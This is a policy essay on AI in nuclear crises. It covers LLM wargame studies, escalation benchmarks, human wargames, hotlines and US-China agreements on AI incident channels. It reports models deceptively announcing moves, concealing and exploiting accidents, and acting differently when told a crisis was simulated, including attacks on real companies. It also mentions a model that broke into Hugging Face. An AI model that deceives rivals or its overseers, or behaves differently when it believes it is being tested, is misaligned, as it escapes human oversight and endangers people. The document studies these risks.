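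Kempkey and colleagues attribute the Cold War's success in containing smaller wars partly to direct communication, decisions that took hours, and clear nuclear limits. The incident with the Chinese ship shows how a smaller war can test that kind of restraint. While the United States was fighting Iran, a chatbot's mistake nearly brought US troops into a confrontation with China.

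## Simulated crises played by AI models and by people

In the case of the Chinese ship, a chatbot only misidentified a cargo. In 2026, several researchers simulated crises in which AI models led or advised nuclear-armed states. In the best-known experiment, the models crossed the nuclear threshold in nearly every game. How worrying that is depends largely on the rules of the game and the wording of the prompts.

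### Twenty-one games

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, matched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other and against copies of themselves in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. One player led Alpha, which had better technology and more warheads, and the other led Beta, which had the larger army and a leader with a reputation for being unpredictable. Payne modelled the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

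On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, publicly announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

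The table gives the share of games in which each model, and at least one side, reached a given level or went higher.

| Level | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 | At least one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as announcing that the weapons are under consideration | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Nuclear strike on a military target | 86% | 79% | 64% | 95% |
| Threat to destroy cities | 64% | 29% | 36% | 76% |
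| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% | three times in all |

The 95 per cent figure may slightly overstate nuclear use. Payne's ladder ranks a threat to destroy cities above a strike on a military target, so a side that made the threat counts as having reached both levels even if it never fired anything. The only game that stayed below nuclear use was between two copies of GPT-5.2, which played 40 turns without going beyond signalling.

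In about 650 choices, the models never picked any of the eight options that gave something up, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. Their mildest choice, made 45 times, was to send their forces back to where they had started. After one side took a step at the nuclear level, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. Nine open-ended games could run for 40 turns, while twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. It reached the level of nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Rival models had come to predict restraint from it. In one game, Gemini forecast that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces, just before GPT-5.2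 chose a series of nuclear strikes.

But the games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios. One briefing warned that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and added, "The side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate." In another, the regime faced destruction. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario. The games show that GPT-5.2's restraint could disappear, but not that a deadline alone was enough to remove it.

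The scenario about an imminent attack resembles Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and its prompt states that striking first brings an advantage. Both sides received the same briefing, so each was told that the other was about to launch before either had decided anything. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. In another game, Claude first withdrew its forces. It wrote that its intelligence was only moderately reliable, "with significant gaps", and that acting on it could cause the war it wanted to prevent. Claude later escalated and won. A model can therefore question a false alarm, as Petrov did in 1983, but Gemini's game shows that an officer could not rely on a model to do so.

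### What the rules rewarded

On each turn, the side that chose the higher rung of the escalation ladder gained territory, and a larger gap between the two choices meant a larger gain. A big enough lead ended the game. The rules counted mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win. The models were not given the numbers assigned to the rungs, but they were shown the changes in territory.

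Under these rules, a side that surrendered lost as completely as one whose cities had been destroyed, whereas a real leader who gives up a province still has the rest of the country. The briefings also described backing down as ruinous, for instance because allies would defect. That makes the models' refusal to concede much less surprising. Still, the lack of even a token concession is striking, since Kennedy's private promise to remove US missiles from Turkey helped to end the Cuban crisis. However, Payne's ladder had no option for trading concessions.

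Other games have a similar bias. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes a strategy game in which a model gets three points for a win, one for a draw, and none for either a loss or mutual destruction. A model that is about to lose therefore scores no worse if it destroys both sides. The prompt begins by naming nuclear and military victory as the ways to win, and the game's designers admit that this steers models away from a peaceful draw.

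The language a model reasons in can change its decision. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state on the last move of a game against a rival with no nuclear weapons. The prompt said that the state's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians. In one version, the state was already certain to win, so a strike was pointless. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English, but never in 30 runs in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to write out all analysis in English raised the rate to 93 per cent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 per cent.

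Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that models might lean towards escalation because of their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been published on how to accept defeat or stop a nuclear war after it begins. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private, where no model can learn from them. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the AI companies can check it against the training data.

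### Accidents that nobody admitted

Payne also built accidents into his games. Whenever a side chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the computer would replace it with an action one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. There were 46 accidents, spread over 18 of the 21 games.

The prompts invited models to consider telling their rivals about an accident, but none did. Some tried to exploit the accidents instead. After one, Gemini wrote that its rival now probably thought it more reckless than it was, and that it would use this impression to secure its gains. The rivals treated accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to the well-known human error of attributing others' behaviour to character and overlooking circumstances.

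Rivals sometimes had good reason to read an accident as deliberate, because the models' announcements were so often false. Suppose a state deliberately goes further than it announced in 60 of every 100 nuclear moves, roughly Claude's rate at the highest levels, and accidents push one in ten of the other 40 too far. Only 4 of the 64 moves that break its word are accidents, so a rival is right to assume the worst. If the state deliberately breaks its word in only 5 of every 100 moves, and the accident rate stays the same, about two-thirds of the broken promises are accidents, and the rival should at least ask. A state that bluffs routinely will find it hard to convince anyone of a real mistake, even over a working hotline.

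Accidents caused two of the three all-out wars. In one, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, one rung below all-out war. In the other, it had chosen nuclear strikes that it called "strictly limited to military targets", and the computer raised that choice by three rungs. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne's totals for each model include these accidents. The objection is fair, because without them GPT-5.2's figure for all-out war would be zero, the same as Claude's. Payne's accidents also always escalated the conflict, whereas a real fault can just as easily stop a missile from launching. They happened about once every seven turns, so the games are useful for studying how models respond to an accident but not for estimating how often one would happen.

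### An adviser that changes its answer

"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He expects models to advise human strategists instead, and said some already do. For that role, what a model recommends when an officer asks it a question matters more than how it plays a long game.

In an earlier study from 2024, Rivera and colleagues reported that most models escalated conflicts between invented countries, sometimes suddenly and with no clear pattern. Lamparth and colleagues found that year that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and that small changes to the scenario affected the models' choices.

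The largest test so far is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about whether to escalate in a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each prompt to each of the eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

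In the escalation scenarios, models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear force ranged from 8 per cent (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23 per cent (Z.ai's GLM). Nearly all of these were threats. No model used nuclear force in 2 per cent or more of its answers, and Claude never did.

Individual models often answered the same prompt differently from one run to the next. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and allowed a normal amount of randomness in the models' output, but the crisis stayed the same.

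A model can give different answers to the same question, and an officer who asks once sees only one of them. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. If five officers in different offices each ask it the same question once, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of them gets that recommendation. That officer has no way of knowing that the others got something milder. If one officer asks five times, there is still a 33 per cent chance that the nuclear threat never comes up. The officer would have to ask 14 times to be 95 per cent sure of seeing it.

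Human advisers change their minds too. Jensen and colleagues did not put the questions to people, so nobody knows whether experts would be more consistent. But a human adviser who recommended a blockade on Monday and a nuclear threat on Tuesday would have to explain what had changed. A model that starts afresh on Tuesday has no memory of its earlier advice, and it can defend either recommendation fluently.

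A more consistent model is not necessarily a better adviser. Google's Gemini was the most consistent in the escalation scenarios, with all five runs agreeing on 72 per cent of prompts, but it also chose nuclear use most often. An officer can at least treat disagreement between runs as a warning that the question is close, provided the software shows the disagreement instead of only a single answer.

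On average, models also chose a nuclear option more often when they advised North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when they advised the United States (about 10 per cent). Jensen and colleagues could not tell whether this reflects North Korea's real doctrine or only how people write about the country. If it reflects doctrine, it could help an officer who is using a model to play North Korea in an exercise, but otherwise it could lead the officer to expect an attack that nobody has planned.

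The format also has limits. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the prompts, models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers, usually to combine options or attach conditions. An officer who asked an open question would probably get more answers of this kind.

### Human teams with a hackable arsenal

Human players have been more reluctant than AI models to use nuclear weapons. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a wargame with 580 players, many of them with military or government experience. They formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, a neighbour seized a border region. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

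Some teams learned that they had a cyber exploit, a way of hacking the enemy's nuclear command system to stop it launching. Some learned that the enemy had one against them. For the other teams, either both sides had an exploit or neither did. Teams were assigned to these scenarios at random. No team used nuclear weapons when only it had an exploit, but 9 per cent did when only the enemy had one.

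| Nuclear use in the second scenario | Enemy could not hack the team's system | Enemy could hack the team's system |
|---|---|---|
| Team had an exploit | 21% | 11% |
| Team had no exploit | 0% | 0% |

Players with vulnerable command systems mostly held back, although many theorists expected a state in that position to fire early, before it lost the ability to fire at all. Several said they were careful because they doubted whether their own weapons would work. The teams that became bold were those with an exploit, even though the game described its effects in the same uncertain terms as those of the enemy's exploit. In the second scenario, just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway.

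If the groups were about equal in size, the percentages represent only about nine teams. But if the exploit had made no difference, the chance that all nine would be teams with an exploit would be less than 1 in 500. The result is worrying and bears on the offence claim, because players with a secret exploit against the enemy's computers often combined it with conventional attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces, and AI that finds software flaws could persuade more governments that they have such an exploit.

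Some vulnerable teams created a different danger by giving junior commanders the authority to launch, or handing the decision to a machine, to make sure they could retaliate. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under that order, a hacker with no nuclear weapons could have started a nuclear war. Schneider and colleagues recommend spreading command systems over many connected sites, so that no attacker can be confident of disabling them. *Cyber operations and nuclear stability*, a later article, adds that central hubs can tempt states into deliberate escalation, while complicated networks make unintended escalation more likely.

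The 9 per cent for people and the 95 per cent in Payne's games measure different things. A human team made one plan for each scenario, whereas the two sides in an average game of Payne's made about 31 choices between them. If each choice carried a 9 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of nuclear use at least once in 31 choices would be about 95 per cent. Payne's models reached the level of nuclear use in somewhere between 4 and 11 per cent of their choices, depending on how many did so on the last turn.

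That doesn't prove that models are as cautious as people. The human teams were already facing an invasion and a nuclear mobilisation, while many of the models' choices came early in a crisis. No real lives were at stake in either experiment, as in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, but the human players had colleagues to restrain them, which Payne's models did not. One human player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for wanting to use the arsenal.

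### Would people believe a machine's threat?

Some of the human teams thought an automatic system would frighten the enemy. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders", a reference to the Soviet Perimeter system. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether threats that rely on such systems are more believable than ordinary ones.

Their reasoning comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other has to. Similarly, a leader who threatens nuclear war may be bluffing, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal, but a machine isn't deterred by that unless someone has programmed it to be.

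Suppose a country would lose 10 units by giving in to a threat and 1,000 in a nuclear attack. It should give in if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 1 per cent. A leader whose threat seems only 0.5 per cent likely to be real could therefore win by handing control of the attack to a machine that seems 2 per cent likely to launch it. The machine should never fire if the other side gives in, but it might still do so by mistake.

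Schwartz and Horowitz described a future Russian invasion of Estonia to British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Each person read one version of a Russian threat: vague, explicitly nuclear, or explicitly nuclear and automated. Explicit threats were more believable than vague ones and made people more willing to give in. All three samples gave some evidence that automation strengthened a threat further, but the results were inconsistent.

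Automation also had drawbacks for the state making the threat. Compared with a vague threat, an automated one made the public see Russia as more dangerous and want higher military spending. The public also thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, though the members of parliament did not. As in the security dilemma, a threat meant to make a rival back down could therefore lead it to arm itself.

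A survey probably exaggerates how well such a threat would work. Respondents had to accept that the Russian system was automatic, but a real government would wonder whether somebody in Moscow could still switch it off. There is no obvious way to prove that nobody can. People also answer differently when they play out a crisis. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compared a survey with a wargame on whether tailored nuclear weapons make escalation more likely. The survey suggested that they do, but the effect was weaker in the game.

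### From games to real crises

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, and it would be hard to recognise it as the same model.

| Experiment | Situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Long crisis with a nuclear-armed rival | Reached the level of nuclear use in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Similar, but with little time and often with survival at stake | Reached it in every game |
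| Touchent | One move against a rival that could not retaliate, with instructions to win | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question on an expert's scenario | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

A single figure for how readily a model uses nuclear weapons is therefore close to meaningless. These experiments measure how a model behaves in a particular situation with particular instructions, so an armed force would have to test its own system with the prompts and documents its officers use.

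Models may also behave differently because they can tell that a crisis is invented. Touchent found that several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike but took part when the same decision was a move in a board game. These models might also refuse in a real crisis, but they might mistake a real plan for an exercise, since staff officers often use scenarios and code names. In the hacking incidents of 2026, Anthropic's models attacked real companies after being told that they were in a simulation.

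Newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested, so his percentages are out of date. Some of the differences between companies' models may last longer. Payne saw similar patterns when an earlier generation of models played a simpler game. OpenAI's models were trusting, Google's were ruthless and Anthropic's were flexible. But that is one comparison by one researcher, and companies can change a model's behaviour whenever they train a new version.

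Panda and Reddie think that games between models can teach us about models but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* is more hopeful, arguing that nuclear theory rests on a few historical crises and that AI simulations could test its assumptions across many scenarios. These views conflict only if models are used as stand-ins for leaders. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) gives reason to doubt that they are good ones. In its wargame for defence attachés, the AI adversary's moves were highly rational and could leave out leaders' psychology and the politics of their regimes.

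Payne's strongest argument is that nobody could look for these tendencies in a real crisis. No government would stage a nuclear accident to see whether its AI adviser suggests disclosing it. In the games, no model told its rival about an accident, and developers can now test for this fault and try to correct it. For that purpose, it doesn't matter much whether the fault would appear in 5 or 50 per cent of real crises.

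The most useful experiment would put people and AI on the same team, since that is how armed forces plan to use AI. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more wargames of this kind. In a game like Schneider's, researchers could give half of the human teams an AI adviser and the other half only a written briefing. They could then give both groups a false report and count how many teams in each acted on it.

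## Hotlines and agreements between rival states

A government that mistakes an accident for an attack needs to hear from the other side quickly, and to believe what it hears. During the Cuban missile crisis, a letter from one leader to the other took half a day to arrive. The United States and the Soviet Union spent the next 25 years building faster and more routine ways to talk, and in 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI.

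### What Washington and Moscow built

| Year | Measure | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | A direct text link between the two capitals | Leaders' messages took hours to arrive. |
| 1971 | A promise to report at once any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon | One side could take the other's accident for an attack. |
| 1972 | Rules for warships and aircraft that meet at sea | Crews harassed each other and misread each other's signals. |
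| 1987 | Nuclear risk reduction centres in both capitals | Routine notices had no fixed route. |
| 1988 | At least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches | A test can look like the start of an attack. |

The 1963 hotline used teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films. Text gives leaders time to think and translators time to get the wording right. Operators sent test messages every hour, so they would probably find a fault before the line was needed in a crisis.

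The naval agreement of 1972 set rules for captains. It banned mock attacks on the other side's ships and set out signals for manoeuvres, and officers from both navies met every year to review incidents. But in February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones that were sailing through waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea. Rules like these help with misunderstandings, but they help much less in a real dispute like this one, where the Soviet captains understood what the Americans were doing and objected to it.

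The risk reduction centres mostly handle routine messages, such as notices of missile tests. This is useful because staff who exchange messages every week know that the equipment works and who is at the other end. The launch notices covered only American and Soviet long-range missiles, so they would not have helped with the Norwegian research rocket of 1995.

### Calls that helped

The American and Soviet governments used the hotline dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks, and in 1983 the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called it "invaluable in major crises". During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, for example, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, which Israel said it had mistaken for an Egyptian one. An American carrier sent aircraft towards the ship, and Soviet commanders could have thought that the United States was joining the war.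 President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier where the aircraft were going and why. Soviet ships in the area could then see that the aircraft did nothing else.

A hotline transmits lies as quickly as accurate information. When President Carter used the US-Soviet hotline to protest at the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Leonid Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, although they had just killed its leader.

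The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* lists an October 2020 scare among the past crises between China and the United States. Chinese leaders feared that the United States would attack before its presidential election. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart to say that no attack was coming. Unlike American intelligence agencies after Able Archer, Milley treated the rival's fear as real, and he risked very little by calling if he was wrong.

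The risk reduction centres have kept working even when relations were very bad. In November 2024 Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile can carry nuclear warheads, and American satellites could not have detected from the launch that this one carried none. Russia had notified the United States of the launch through its centre about half an hour earlier, although the 1988 agreement did not require notice for a missile of that range.

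Nobody can say what would have happened without these messages. The conflict-prevention organisation Crisis Group says that hotlines and maritime rules between the United States and China have added to stability, and notes that the two countries had gone without a major incident since 2001. This is weak evidence, because if such incidents happened once in twenty years on average without the hotlines and rules, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of seeing none in 21 years. The two governments had also set up a presidential hotline three years before the 2001 incident, in which an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island.

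### Calls that nobody made or answered

On 9 March 2022 an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed near Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres from the border. It had no warhead and killed nobody. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and their armies have a hotline, but India did not use it to warn Pakistan. Pakistan's military announced the intrusion the next day. India admitted on 11 March that it had fired the missile by accident, and later dismissed three air force officers.

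India and Pakistan had agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but the agreement doesn't cover cruise missiles, and nobody can give advance notice of an accident. After India launched a BrahMos cruise missile by accident, it needed to call Pakistan within minutes but took two days. Pakistan did not retaliate, perhaps because the countries were not in a crisis and a single unarmed missile made little sense as an attack. In May 2025, when the two countries were firing missiles at each other, a Pakistani officer would have had no reason to think a BrahMos had been launched by accident.

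China has several times refused to talk. Karson and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that American calls went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after the Hainan collision. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. China's defence ministry said it declined because the Americans had not created the right atmosphere.

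China had already said publicly that the balloon was a civilian airship blown off course by the wind. American officials were sure it was for spying, but Milley later said the wind probably had pushed it off course. China may therefore have been telling the truth about the route, but the Americans had little reason to believe it because they didn't believe what China said about the purpose, and a call might not have changed that.

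These lines fail for several reasons. Chinese officials have compared American proposals for crisis mechanisms to a seat belt for a driver who intends to speed, meaning that the mechanisms would encourage the United States to take more risks near China. Refusing a call is also an easy way to show anger. It is also unclear who should answer. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* explains that the United States has long avoided suggesting that China's defence minister is the right counterpart for its own, and the minister does not command China's forces. Finally, the defence line is slow because officials must give 48 hours' notice to arrange a call, according to Karson and Koh. The FBI has described AI-assisted intrusions that took under three hours, so an attacker could complete sixteen in a row before the call began.

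In November 2025 Hegseth announced that the American and Chinese armed forces would set up channels "to deconflict and deescalate" (Pritchett, 2025, *US, China agree to open direct military hotline after Xi-Trump summit*). Almost eleven months later they agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible" (Xinhua, 2026, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*), so they had evidently not finished one.

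### Promises of human control

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted by Renshaw and Hunnicutt in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said something like this "in some form": the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. North Korea has not, nor has Israel, which does not admit to having nuclear weapons.

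In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The sentence that Biden and Xi agreed on covers only the decision itself. If an AI system showed a president 200 missiles that did not exist, failing to have a person check it would break the broader promise but not the narrower one, because the president would still make the decision.

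No government is known to have wanted AI to make the launch decision, so the governments that made the pledges gave up little. Officials can still use the pledges as a basis for asking harder questions. Before the Beijing summit in May, CNAS (2026) proposed that the two governments move their discussion of AI in nuclear operations to working level. That seems the right next step, because experts could then discuss which warning systems use AI and how a person checks them.

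### The summits of 2026

After a meeting in May 2024, American and Chinese officials held no formal talks on AI for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called this remarkable given how fast the technology was developing. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for AI incidents.

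The announcement of the US-China incident channel was very short. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The White House said both governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's version uses "AI" throughout. This difference is harmless, but it would matter if the two sides differed over the word "incident", which the White House left undefined. The American government has also limited what the talks may become, with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, saying that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

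Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. His words, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), describe at least two different agreements. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A drone that finishes its flight alone after a jammer cuts the signal would be covered by the first version but probably not by the second.

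Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. China's account said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The leaders may well have meant what they said, but an officer who wonders whether a swarm of drones counts as a major action has no text to consult. If the two governments remember the conversation differently, each can accuse the other of breaking its word. Trump and Xi will have an early chance to put the agreement in writing when they meet again in Miami, which is due to happen in mid-December.

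Even a clearly worded agreement requiring human involvement would not cover the failures that have happened, because people approved both the strike on the school in Minab and the plan to intercept the Chinese ship. A useful rule would also have to say what the human must check.

### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a United Nations convention on inhumane weapons. The talks require consensus, so a single country can block a result. Their mandate through 2026 was to draft elements of a possible agreement, leaving open whether it would be binding. No treaty on these weapons is in force. In December 2024 the General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution in favour of further talks by 166 votes to 3, with Russia against. The United States voted for that resolution but against a similar one a year later.

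Definitions are a large part of the difficulty. China has said it would ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its definition covers only weapons that meet several conditions, including that nobody can stop them once they have started. Hardly any general would want such a weapon, so banning it would change little. The drones in Ukraine that finish an attack without a pilot would need a different rule.

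A separate series of conferences on responsible military AI has asked countries for less. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its declaration, and the two leading powers, the United States and China, did not, according to Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) in *AI Policies for Defense and Security*.

### The trouble with verification

Sceptics argue strongly that nobody can check any of these promises. Inspectors under the nuclear treaties could count missiles and silos, but inspectors cannot measure how much human judgement goes into a decision. A drone that needs a pilot's approval looks the same as one that does not, and its owner can change the software an hour after the inspectors leave. An officer who approves a target every 20 seconds would also pass an inspection, despite having little time to exercise judgement. States that suspect each other of cheating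 have a reason to cheat first.

Notification avoids most of these problems. Russia gave up nothing by announcing its missile in 2024, and American satellites could confirm the launch. If a rival sends no notice, the other side knows no less than it would have without the arrangement. Karson and Koh therefore propose an AI channel that is voluntary, limited to technical facts and free of enforceable commitments. They would have civilian agencies run it, because military contacts usually suffer first when relations worsen. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose adding shared definitions, routine exchanges and a joint review after each incident. Their model is a 1998 maritime agreement under which American and Chinese officers discuss encounters at sea. The model is sensible, but China cancelled meetings under it in 2022 to protest against Nancy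 Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

The reply works less well for accidents than for tests. A notice of a missile test describes something the other side can watch. "Our AI agent attacked your power company by mistake" is a claim about intentions, which a state that had attacked on purpose might also make.

The timing of a rival's report helps to distinguish accidents from deliberate attacks. Suppose that half of all serious intrusions from the rival's territory are accidents, and that the rival reports 80 per cent of these before the victim complains. Suppose it also reports 10 per cent of its deliberate attacks early, passing them off as accidents. If the victim receives an early report, the chance that the intrusion was an accident is 89 per cent. Without one, the chance falls to 18 per cent, which is dangerous if the rival is silent only because it has not noticed the accident. A denial made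 after the complaint is almost no evidence either way, because a rival would deny an attack whether or not it was guilty.

### What an AI incident notice would have to contain

If the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had instead broken into a Chinese bank, American officials would first have needed to help the bank stop the intrusion, by sending it the addresses the model was using, the passwords it had stolen and the programs it had left behind. They would also have had a record of the model's actions. If they had handed it over before the bank shared its own records, and the two matched, China would have known that the Americans had identified the right culprit and were hiding little.

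That would still not prove an accident, because a spy agency keeps records too. The model's instructions, the test plan and a chance to question the engineers would help. A determined government could forge the documents or stage an escape as cover for spying, though reporting the escape would mean giving up the operation. The most persuasive evidence would probably be what the Americans did next, such as shutting the model down and returning the data.

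A government cannot easily prove that an attack was the work of a rogue actor, because it has to show that it did not give an order. A battle in Syria suggests one way to make such a denial more credible. In February 2018, several hundred fighters attacked a base that held American troops. American officers called their Russian counterparts on a line that the two militaries used to avoid clashes, and the Russians said that the fighters were not theirs. American aircraft then killed many of the fighters, including Russian mercenaries. The call allowed the Americans to defend the base without fighting the Russian army, but the denial meant that Moscow could not protect the men it had disowned. A government that disowns a group of hackers could similarly arrest them or let the victim disable their servers. If it does neither, the victim has good reason to doubt the denial.

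Karson and Koh would keep questions of blame off the channel and handle clearly hostile acts by states elsewhere. That would keep the channel from becoming a place for accusations. But in the first hours, neither government may know whether it is dealing with an accident, a gang or an army, so the people on duty will have to accept messages about all three. They can still stick to facts and leave each government to draw its own conclusions.

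Some facts are risky to share with a rival. If a model broke in through an unknown flaw in common software, an honest notice would reveal the flaw to the rival's hackers before anyone had fixed it. Officials could send the attacker's addresses first and the flaw later, but the victim would be exposed for longer. Stronger networks would ease the problem, as in the "rideout" strategy for AI, because a bank that can keep working through an intrusion can wait for details of the flaw.

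A government also has to know that there has been an incident. The public learned of Anthropic's test incident of January 2026 more than six months after it happened. Karson and Koh concede that neither country has a well-developed domestic system for reporting AI incidents, but they would rather start on the channel now than wait for one. They are right, because the channel and the reporting systems can be developed together. Until companies report such events within hours, though, an American official could answer a call from Beijing promptly and honestly but be wrong, because the government had not yet been told of the incident.
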